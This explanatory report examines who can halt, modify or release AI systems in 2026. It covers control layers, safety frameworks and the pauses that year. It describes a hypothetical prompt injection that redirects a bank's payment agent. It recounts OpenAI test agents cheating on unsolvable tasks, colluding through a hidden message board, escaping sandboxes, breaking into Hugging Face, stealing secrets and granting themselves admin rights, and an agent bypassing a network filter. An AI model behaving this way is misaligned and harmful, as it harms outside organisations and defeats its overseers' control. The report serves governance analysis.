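# Who Can Halt, Modify or Release an AI System

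## What it takes to halt, change or release an AI system

Controlling an AI system means being able to stop it, change it and put it into use. Several organisations usually share that control, because one company trains a model, another may own the computers it runs on, and a third builds it into a product or business process. Which of them can in practice halt a system, change its safeguards or release it, and who can overrule them? These questions arose several times in 2026. In June, a US government order took two models made by the developer Anthropic offline. In September, a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of the company from military contracts, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Several developers also paused work on their own models during the year.

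### From the weights to the action

A model is stored as a set of files containing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the files and enough computing power can run the model. Running a model to produce outputs is called inference. For frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, inference takes many specialised chips in data centres, which the developer owns or rents from a cloud company. Most customers never handle the files or the chips. They send text to the provider's interface, which checks who is calling, filters inputs and outputs, and passes permitted inputs to the model.

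More software, known as the harness, surrounds the model on the customer's side. It gives the model its instructions, its memory and a list of tools. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida whom USA Today interviewed in September 2026, compared the model to an actor and the harness to the stage and the script. Together, the model and harness make an agent, a system that takes actions as well as answering questions. What the agent can affect depends on its permissions, which are the logins and access rights that other systems will accept from it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber security agencies in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, treats these permissions as the direct measure of how much risk an agent can introduce.

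### A payment agent at a bank

A hypothetical bank uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The model's developer runs it on rented chips in a cloud company's data centres. The bank wrote the harness and gave the agent a login to its payment system. For each invoice, the harness sends the developer's interface a request containing the document, the bank's instructions and the list of tools. The interface checks the bank's key and forwards the text to a server that has the model's weights in memory. The model returns only a line of text proposing a payee and an amount. The harness turns that line into a payment instruction, and the payment system checks the agent's login and makes the payment. Every payment needs all of these layers, so a break in any of them should stop the next payment.

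Now suppose that the agent has 400 invoices to work through, and that the first contains hidden text instructing it to send every payment to a new account, an attack known as prompt injection. By the time a clerk notices, 60 payments have gone to the wrong account, 15 more are waiting in the payment system, and the agent has yet to reach the other 325. Halting the agent can protect the 325 but does not recover the 60. Whether the 15 can be stopped depends on the payment system, which contains no AI. An opinion article in Gulf News likewise concludes from a similar hypothetical case that stopping the agent may not cancel an instruction it has already sent, and that stopping further changes to customer records does not correct earlier ones.

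The layers differ in who can act, how quickly they can act, and what keeps running even after they do. The speeds below are estimates based on how such systems usually work.

| Layer | Who can stop the agent there | How fast | What keeps running | What stays done, besides the 60 payments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer, or anyone else with a copy, each for its own copy only | Slow: staff must find every copy, and servers that have already loaded the model go on until someone stops them | Copies in other hands; the bank's harness | Payments that go out while staff are still looking for copies |
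| Inference | The cloud company, by cutting power or network; the developer, by shutting down servers | Minutes at one site, longer if the work moves to another | Backup sites; the harness, which may call a different model | Half-finished invoices, such as a changed supplier record with no payment to match |
| Provider's interface | The developer, by blocking the bank's key or withdrawing the model | Seconds to minutes, from the next request on | The model, for other customers; the harness, which may call a different model | Any proposed payment that has already come back to the bank |
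| Harness | The bank's engineers | Seconds, once someone with access acts | Helper agents and scheduled jobs on other machines; the payment system | Instructions already in the payment queue |
| Permissions | The bank's administrators | At once, if the payment system checks the login at every payment; otherwise when the session expires | The agent, which can still read, draft and use its other logins | Changes the agent made through those other logins |

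The condition in the last row matters because a system may check an agent's rights only once, at start-up. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn against this, because an attacker can keep using a permission that should have lapsed. The same flaw would let the bank's agent keep making payments after an administrator had withdrawn its rights. The agencies also warn that agents can create sub-agents without operators always seeing it, so an engineer who stops the main process may leave others running.

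Some suppliers now sell products that halt AI agents at the permissions layer. Axios, in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, describes one from MuleSoft, a subsidiary of the software company Salesforce, that lets an operator halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. The product then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims the halt holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but Axios reports no outside test of this claim.

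For the 60 payments, however, the speed of the switch matters less than how long somebody takes to notice the problem. On 28 July 2026, the security team at the AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's body for testing advanced models, saw unusual data transfers during a routine cyber evaluation. AISI says it contained the incident within roughly one hour of discovery, but that doesn't show how long the agents had been active before then. Its investigation found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent had acted without authorisation on the live internet against real people and organisations, 19 times in all. According to ICAEW's *Cyber roundup* (2026), the harmful activity included attempts to insert malicious code into an open code project. Axios reports that OpenAI now requires its responders to pause suspect activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.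 If the bank's agent handled two invoices a minute, it would make another 60 payments in that time.

### Why there is no single plug

Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, told USA Today that halting an AI system in one building or data centre "could be trivially easy", by cutting the power or blocking internet access. Halting a model that runs in many places is harder. The Indian Express (2026) points to infrastructure spread over data centres around the world, with backup systems that preserve the work of any site that fails. Engineers build those backups to keep a service running through a power cut, and they work just as well when someone cuts the power deliberately.

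Cutting off a whole data centre also stops everything else that runs there. Vermeer worries about incentives, because an operator that uses the switch faces angry customers and possible claims for damages. If it bears no liability for not using the switch, using it may never be rational. The Indian Express adds that an abrupt stop could disrupt power grids and financial systems, and that hackers could seize the switch. It also says most experts consider such switches impractical, but it cites no survey, so this seems to be the reporter's impression.

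Models are also interchangeable, up to a point. Nguyen said that if his connection to OpenAI failed, he could switch to Anthropic, then to a model on a private cloud, and as a last resort to a Chinese model. He described a harness as 20 to 30 lines of code, which can sit anywhere on the internet and often on several computers, and concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would be guaranteed to stop an agent. This seems right for an agent whose owner is hiding or unknown, but it is too pessimistic for the bank, which knows where its harness runs and can switch it off.

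Nguyen's argument does apply to the developer, though, even in the bank's case. Many businesses would want a second model on standby in case the first goes down. If the bank has one, then as soon as the developer blocks the bank's key, the harness sends invoice number 76 to a rival's model with the same instructions and login, and the payments continue even though the developer has stopped its own model. A supplier's power to halt a system therefore depends on whether the customer has a substitute ready, which the supplier may have no way of knowing.

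### The British guidance on emergency controls

On 20 August 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published a post advising organisations that use AI agents. The advice is interim and has no legal force. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* notes that formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC's central demand is that an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" on autonomous agents immediately. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the agency accepts this may take more than stopping the AI process. It wants controls that can also quickly restrict network access and interrupt communication between the agents and the infrastructure that runs the model.

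In the bank's case, those are three separate steps, and each stops something the others miss. Stopping the process ends the main agent but perhaps not its helpers. Cutting the link to the model leaves the helpers without a model to direct them, provided the standby model is disconnected too. Restricting the network prevents any remaining software from reaching the payment system. The bank can take all three steps without asking the developer or the cloud company.

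Much of the remaining advice is about limiting what an agent can reach when someone needs to halt it. The NCSC counts every key, access grant and open session available to an agent as part of its "blast radius", and recommends short-lived credentials and a distinct identity for each agent. If the agent's requests must pass through a proxy, the proxy can add the credential so that the agent never holds it. The bank could then end all access by closing that proxy. Networks should refuse connections by default. The NCSC grades network restrictions on four levels, from unrestricted access to no external network and a model hosted on the organisation's own premises. At that top level, neither the developer nor the cloud company can switch the model off, because it runs in the bank's building.

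The NCSC also distinguishes three degrees of human oversight. People may approve each action before it happens, watch and intervene, or leave the agent to run without review. For the first 60 payments, only approval in advance would have helped, and only if the clerk had looked at the account number. Watching offers limited protection because agents can act faster than people can review. Earlier NCSC guidance raised this risk, as Infosecurity Magazine reported in *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*. For higher-risk uses, the agency wants named people to be responsible for the agent, and it suggests that organisations run agents in office hours before letting them run at night and on weekends. Harshil Parikh of the security company Checkmarx says in Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI* that someone has to be able to stop the agent "immediately, without a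 meeting".

### Authority, ability and three powers

Parikh's meeting shows that legal authority and practical ability can belong to different parties. Legal authority is the right, under law or contract, to order a halt, a change or a release. Practical ability is the technical and organisational means to carry it out. The bank's board has the authority to stop the agent but probably no login to do it. The engineer on night duty has the login but may hesitate to stop a day's payments on her own judgement. A regulator may have the right to order a halt, but it needs the bank's staff to obey. The cloud company could cut the servers at any time, though its contract may give it no right to do so because of what a tenant's customer is doing. Vermeer argues that whoever pulls a government switch needs to act quickly and be fairly sure that it is necessary, and that both are harder for an official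 than for the model's operator.

The powers to change and release a system are distributed differently from the power to halt it. Releasing a system requires every layer to cooperate. The developer must offer the model, someone must supply the chips, and the bank must connect the agent and grant it a login. Any of them can refuse, but a refusal has little effect if the others can find a substitute. Restarting after a halt is also a small release decision. Gulf News advises businesses to decide in advance who may approve it, because a restart before staff have checked the records can let the original fault continue.

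Whoever controls a part of the system can modify it. Changing the weights requires a copy of them and the means to retrain. The developer controls the filters at its interface, and the bank controls the instructions in the harness and the agent's permissions. Modification includes removing safeguards, and it can have the same effect as halting or releasing a system. The developer can effectively halt the bank's agent by retraining the model to refuse payment tasks, and can release whatever a filter blocked by removing the filter. It is also hard for the developer and the bank to see each other's changes. The bank calls the same interface before and after the developer alters the model, and the developer cannot tell whether the bank's clerk still approves payments.

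A safety measure is optional for an actor who can remove it without anyone else's consent, so the same measure can be optional for one actor but not another. A bank's rule that a clerk must approve payments above a certain sum is optional for the bank. The model's training to refuse certain requests is optional for the developer but not for the bank. If the developer has published the weights, however, anyone with a copy and some skill can try to train the refusals away. A spending limit can even be optional for the agent, if its login lets it edit its own permissions. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners would forbid that arrangement, and they insist that designers or operators, never the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

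Here too, a party may be able to make a change that it has no authority to make. If a regulator requires the clerk's approval, the bank has no right to drop it, but its engineers can still delete the step from the harness in an afternoon, and the regulator may not find out for months. To prevent this, someone outside the bank would have to hold something the payment requires, such as a second approval code. The NCSC tells organisations not to rely solely on safeguards inside the model because attackers may bypass them. The developer can also weaken or remove those safeguards without asking customers such as the bank.

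## How developers decide to release a model or pause its development

A developer also decides when a model is ready for release and when to stop work on it. The largest developers have published policies on how they make these decisions, usually called safety frameworks. Each framework names a few dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon, and describes the protections the company intends to have before it releases or further develops a model with such a capability. The frameworks cover only the worst harms. OpenAI, for example, defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic calls its framework voluntary in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

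### From the first test to the sign-off

OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows the steps in order. The rules came from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. Testing starts with automated evaluations. For each one, OpenAI sets a score in advance that would suggest the model may have reached a dangerous level. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, to learn what a determined attacker could get out of it. Human experts can then look further.

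The main worry with Astra was cyberattack. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Astra might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led sessions, it also broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

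The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which compares them with two thresholds. A model at the High level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, and a model at the Critical level creates a new kind of risk. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plan and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a general goal. The group weighs all the evidence rather than relying on a single score. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. By 1 September, it had concluded that Astra was Critical.

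A model rated High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. Staff write a report explaining how the harm could occur, which safeguard should prevent it, how well that safeguard performed in tests, and what risk remains. In a test of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran tests designed to give a model the chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving its assigned task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI ran these tests on its own models. Even by its figures, about one jailbreak in twelve got past Astra's refusals, so filters and monitoring had to catch those.

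The advisory group then recommends release, asks for more evidence, or finds the safeguards inadequate, but it cannot block a decision. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and may accept any remaining risk. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group, so that the group cannot "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members and chair for one-year terms. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September (*Safety overview*, 2026), 27 days after it first said it could not rule out the Critical level. Its posts of 18 August and 1 September do not name the person who made the decisions.

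### Who may decide, make exceptions and rewrite the rules

Anthropic makes these decisions using a Risk Report, which covers several models at once. Staff experts draft the report and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the company's responsible scaling policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees, normally receive the report only after that decision.

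Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months, so it can release a new model between two of them. If that model is significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed for the main risks, the company must publish a separate analysis at release. For a model that only its own staff use, Anthropic has 30 days to publish the analysis after determining that the model could pose significantly greater risks, so staff can start using it before outsiders learn of the risk.

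Google DeepMind follows its *Frontier Safety Framework*, whose third version dates from September 2025. The framework's early-warning tests are meant to flag a model before it reaches what the company calls a critical capability level. When a model reaches one, staff write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Google's corporate governance bodies must judge that argument adequate before the company releases the model to the public. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, the review also covers large-scale internal use.

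| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The chief executive or a designee, with advice from the Safety Advisory Group | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google's corporate governance bodies |
| Who can make an exception | The chief executive or a designee, by accepting the remaining risk | The Responsible Scaling Officer, by interpreting the policy; management, by changing a safeguard and reporting it later | The same bodies, by accepting the safety case |
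| Who can overrule them | The board | The board; where the case for going ahead leans heavily on rivals' risks, the board and the Trust must both approve | Google's senior management |
| Who can rewrite the policy | The chief executive or a designee, after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group | The board, after consulting the Trust, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Google |

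None of these companies needs an outsider's consent to make an exception to its framework. At OpenAI, the framework is close to optional for the chief executive, who can accept a risk or change the rule unless the directors step in. Anthropic requires a second signature, but this is a weaker check if the officer who signs reports to the chief executive, as staff normally do. Its requirement that the board approve policy changes is a stronger check.

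Anthropic's rule on existing safeguards allows the company to depart from what a Risk Report describes if it tracks and reports noteworthy changes, generally in a later report. Anthropic adds that lasting changes should not significantly increase the risk, but it makes that judgement itself.

Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks. The law makes it riskier for developers to ignore their published rules, though they still write those rules and may amend them. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet this law and the European Union's AI Act.

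### When a rival moves first

All three frameworks account for less careful competitors. OpenAI may lower its required safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the competitor. These conditions limit OpenAI, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The advisory group may also count competitors' models as part of the baseline risk when it judges ordinary safeguards, so a careless competitor can influence a release decision even if OpenAI never invokes the clause.

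The clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. One critic quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) accused the company of "quietly reducing its safety commitments". Google DeepMind has a similar provision. It describes some of its protections as recommendations to the whole industry, and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether others do.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Anthropic would have to pause development if the safeguards weren't ready. However, a footnote let the company lower the required safeguards if a rival was about to pass the same danger threshold without them. Anthropic dropped the pledge in February 2026 with *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

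Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause because it thought one company's pause might not make the world safer. It argued that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by the person who led the rewrite, defends the change, arguing that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. It also concedes that the old policy had given the impression of a binding promise to pause alone, and that Anthropic was responsible for this. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, notes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the company did not lower any of its existing protections when it dropped the pledge.

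Critics replied that the new text makes it harder to see when Anthropic has gone too far. Chris Painter of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Time magazine in February 2026 that without fixed thresholds danger might build up gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Anthropic says that the situation it fears, in which it would pause while careless rivals pressed on, "has not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the pledge before facing that situation, and nobody can know whether it would have kept it. A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would put the developer at a disadvantage, but Anthropic has now said that it may not stop in those circumstances.

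The current policy still commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. If the company has a highly capable model, or will soon have one, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If there is strong evidence that all competitors at that level have good protections, Anthropic will delay until its own protections match theirs. A model counts as highly capable only if it has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, so a model that could help with biological weapons but falls short of that threshold would not trigger either commitment.

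That leaves out the case in which a rival is both close and careless. Anthropic doesn't promise to delay in that case, but it has replaced its earlier rule with a requirement that the board and the Trust approve going ahead if the company defends the decision mainly by arguing that others already pose similar risks. Anthropic also remains free to pause in any circumstances, as it made explicit in an April amendment (Anthropic, 2026).

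### Why a developer may rationally carry on

The reasoning behind these clauses fits in a short formula. Suppose that releasing a model has a probability *p* of causing harm of size *L*, that the developer would bear a share *s* of that harm, and that halting would cost it *C*. A developer that counts only its own losses halts when:

*p* × *s* × *L* > *C*

A developer has less financial reason to halt a model when others bear part of the harm. In a hypothetical case, going ahead with a model carries a 1% chance of causing $50 billion in harm, and halting costs $200 million. A developer that bore all the harm would expect to lose $500 million by going ahead, so it would halt. If it bore only a tenth, and victims and taxpayers bore the rest, its expected loss would be $50 million and it would go ahead. It would halt only if it bore more than 40% of the harm. A company can rarely bear all of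 a very large loss, because it goes bankrupt first.

If there is also a 70% chance that a rival would cause the same harm anyway, halting prevents only 30% of the expected loss. Even the developer that bears the whole loss would then avoid only $150 million of it by halting, which costs $200 million, so it also carries on. This example puts numbers on the argument in Anthropic's rewrite and OpenAI's clause.

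Two developers who reason this way about each other will both continue, even though halting together would cost them $400 million and prevent at least $500 million in expected harm. The 70% is the developer's own guess about its competitor, and a developer that wants to continue has a reason to guess high. The guess would also be too high if a halt might lead the rival to halt as well. The discount is right only if both releases would lead to the same harm. If each model enables a different attacker, the rival's release does not reduce the harm that the developer would prevent by halting.

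People in a company may also care about harm to strangers, which has the same effect as a larger *s*. A company can try to build in that concern by giving its board a public mission.

### A foundation, a committee and a trust

OpenAI began as a non-profit and now runs its business through a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated public purpose. The non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the corporation's directors. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, oversee charities in their states and could have challenged the restructuring. In October 2025 they allowed it on agreed terms.

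Under those terms the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair may not be a director of the corporation but may observe its board meetings. The committee can require extra safeguards and can halt a release, even if the model has met OpenAI's own risk thresholds. On safety and security questions the corporation's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' returns. Delaware also secured the right to advance notice of significant changes in governance.

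On paper, this goes well beyond the Preparedness Framework of April 2025, under which the committee could review decisions and the board could reverse them. The chief executive no longer has to agree to a halt. But the committee depends on the staff it oversees to tell it about models and to carry out its orders. OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 1 September 2026 do not mention the committee, so its role in the summer's decisions is unclear.

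The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, influence it mainly through a special class of shares that entitles them to elect a majority of the directors. They can change who runs the company, but only through the board. The Responsible Scaling Policy also gives them some direct powers. Since April 2026 they have been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and Anthropic needs their approval for its choice of reviewers. The company must consult the trustees about changes to the policy, but they cannot veto those changes. A sufficiently large supermajority of shareholders can change the Trust's arrangements without the trustees' consent.

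### The five days in November 2023

OpenAI's directors have already tried to use their strongest power, which is to dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the non-profit's board removed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors supported the decision. They had clear legal authority, since the non-profit controlled the business and investors had no right to a say. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion and supplied OpenAI's computing power, had no seat on the board and learned of the dismissal only shortly before the public did.

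The directors had little support for dismissing Altman. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, resigned the same day, and investors pressed for Altman's return. The dismissal also put in doubt a planned share sale that would have valued the company at about $86 billion and from which many employees expected to profit. On 20 November Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. One of them was Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal.

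Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's staff made their threat to leave credible. Microsoft had the computers and extensive rights to OpenAI's technology, so the staff could have continued much of their work there. The board could have kept legal control of OpenAI, but with few people left at the company. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced that Altman would return, and three of the four directors who had voted to dismiss him left the board.

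The episode leaves open whether a board could stop a model. A law firm's review for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had dismissed the chief executive because trust had broken down, not because of concern about product safety or the pace of development. An order to delay one release would threaten fewer jobs and might meet less resistance. But if a chief executive ignored such an order, the board's remedy would be dismissal, which failed in this episode. The 2025 terms gave the board more formal authority, but it still depends on staff, investors and suppliers of computing power.

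### The pauses of 2026

After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI's management decided to pause some development. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, that it had halted reinforcement learning (training in which a model improves by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold for longer. OpenAI cited both the incident and early evidence of Astra's cyber capabilities. Fortune described the pause in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) as the first time the company had paused any development over safety.

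OpenAI did not name an individual decision-maker in its announcement, though under the framework the decision belonged to Altman or someone he had designated. Altman defended the decision publicly, writing that OpenAI had always said it would act if "capabilities were outstripping the pace of safety and alignment" (quoted in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

It is less clear whether the framework obliged OpenAI to pause. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) said the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development. The framework's text is stricter, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI continued some training and testing under tighter security and put a significant number of other tasks on hold, as Axios' *OpenAI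 to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) also reported. This complied with the rule only if OpenAI had already specified those safeguards, and it was up to OpenAI to judge whether it had.

In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. It announced the rewrite on 18 August 2026, eleven days after saying that Astra might already have reached that level.

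OpenAI announced the two-week pause after it had ended. It restarted its largest run on 28 August, after putting new security requirements in place, but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. OpenAI said the new measures had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added roughly 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. *C* is clearly large for a halt of this kind, even one that lasts only weeks.

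Anthropic at first saw no need to follow, saying on 14 August that its most capable models would not require a pause if it kept to the safeguards in its latest report, according to Axios. On 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks. Its models had breached real organisations during tests, so it now had evidence of its own to act on. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for the decision. The pause covered part of Anthropic's training. The phrase "several weeks" suggests that it was temporary, but the paper does not say when all the work resumed.

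OpenAI paused development again in September. On the 20th, an agent in a training run got past a network filter and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). The company ended that run and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents during the summer, when agents probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so OpenAI itself decides when that condition is met.

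It is unclear whether OpenAI has fully resumed the paused work. Its *Safety* news page lists posts from 7 October to 9 November, and no headline mentions an end to the pause. But OpenAI published safety documentation for a model called GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October and introduced GPT-6 Cyber, a model for security work, on 5 November. On 18 November it set out new rules under which training takes place without an internet connection and monitoring automatically stops any work that reaches the internet, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞. The new models and rules suggest that at least some of the paused work has restarted, but OpenAI may have trained the models before the pause or may not count them among its most capable.

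Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was permitted to do. As with the pauses, the evidence came from OpenAI's own testing, and no individual is named as having made the decision. In November, the company's list of its latest models included GPT-6.1 Sol and the original GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the release was apparently still on hold.

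This was a costly decision in a competitive market, and the simplest reading of the formula implies that OpenAI should have gone ahead. It probably held back because the summer's incidents had changed the figures. Another attack by an OpenAI model would have exposed OpenAI in particular to lawsuits, lost customers and political attention, whatever its rivals were doing. That raises the share of the harm the company expects to bear and weakens the argument that someone else would have caused the same harm anyway. If so, OpenAI may become less willing to hold back a model as the incidents recede, since it needs no outsider's consent to release one.

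## How a running AI system is stopped in an emergency

Management can take weeks to decide on a pause, but when a running system does something dangerous, the staff on call have to decide. They may have only minutes, and often don't yet know what is happening. The best-documented example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. The main sources are OpenAI's technical report and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), both published on 26 August. METR's remit covered the agents but not OpenAI's response, so OpenAI's own account is almost the only evidence of who decided what.

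The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can break into software through a specified flaw. OpenAI switched off its usual safeguards to see the full extent of what the models could do. It ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents involved used an unreleased research model and the rest used GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks may have been impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat and found that they could leave messages for each other on an internal server that supplied software packages. Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched, about 1,200 used this message board and about 700 joined the attack.

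### The warnings before July's attack

In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using an earlier message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On 27 June, a security tool flagged unusual network activity. Responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop, perhaps because a hacking test is supposed to produce behaviour that looks like hacking.

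The agents' traffic crashed the server on 4 July. The next day, responders discovered that agents had given themselves administrator rights on it. OpenAI took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement, and cyber tests resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents were on the internet again. According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July response did not understand that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered. They had closed the route they knew about, but what another team had seen in May did not inform the restart.

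The agents began breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of them stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that METR ranked as the most important coordinators. METR suspects that an outside process killed them but does not know which, and OpenAI's timeline has no entry for the stop. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July and disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not yet know that its agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the incident had affected its data.

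### From the alert to the last shutdown

Meanwhile, agents were also attacking OpenAI's own research systems, and those attacks led to the alert that finally got the agents stopped. The table lists the events of 19 July from OpenAI's timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Since the alert | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | – | A security tool flags unusual activity by accounts linked to the package server |
| 14:43 | 2 h 40 min | Agents use stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys |
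| 15:59 | 3 h 56 min | Agents gain full control of a machine outside their sandbox |
| 16:48 | 4 h 45 min | An agent creates an administrator account for itself |
| 17:37 | 5 h 34 min | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 00:55, 20 July | 12 h 52 min | Responders delete that administrator account |

OpenAI says its "incident responders" ordered the stop but names no individual. Teams reported to executive leadership during the response, but OpenAI does not say whether an executive approved the stop or learned of it afterwards. It plans to clarify who may pause or end an activity and who may approve a restart, which suggests that staff were unsure of this in July.

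Copies of the model remained after OpenAI stopped the runs. By 20 July, OpenAI had blocked all launches of ExploitGym and found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, which linked the two incidents. It told Hugging Face that day and the public the next. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model's family and locked away its weights. Two days later, OpenAI stopped all training and inference related to the model and its derivatives. The last shutdown came on 29 July, ten days after the alert, when OpenAI shut down one more little-used version that staff had since found. The training pauses described earlier followed in August.

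### What OpenAI told Congress

On 10 August, Representative Greg Casar led 28 other members of Congress, including Doris Matsui, in demanding more information from OpenAI (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Leads Demand for Information From Open AI About Security Incident*, 2026). In their letter, they asked for the logs and put 23 questions to Sam Altman. Two of the questions concerned the stop: when OpenAI had fully stopped the agent, and at what point it could have halted the incident.

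In its reply to House Democrats, OpenAI said that its engineers were developing "automated shutdown capabilities", according to Reuters' *OpenAI Building 'Automated Shutdown' Capabilities For AI Tools, Letter To Lawmakers Says* (2026). It also said that it would watch its systems' actions more closely and had made it harder for models to reach the internet during safety tests. It referred the lawmakers to its published reports but did not send the logs. Casar dates the reply to 31 August, while The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) dates it to 2 September.

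Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and set a new deadline of 15 September. He listed questions that OpenAI had left open:

- how often its models had reached the internet without permission
- whether anyone or anything had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests
- how OpenAI had classified the models under its Preparedness Framework
- whether it had shared information with law enforcement or any government agency

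He also wrote that OpenAI had let its evaluations continue after both the June and July warnings. This is true of June, but in July OpenAI paused its cyber tests before restarting them. Casar had sent Anthropic similar questions about its models' break-ins, and Anthropic did not release its logs either, according to his office's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026).

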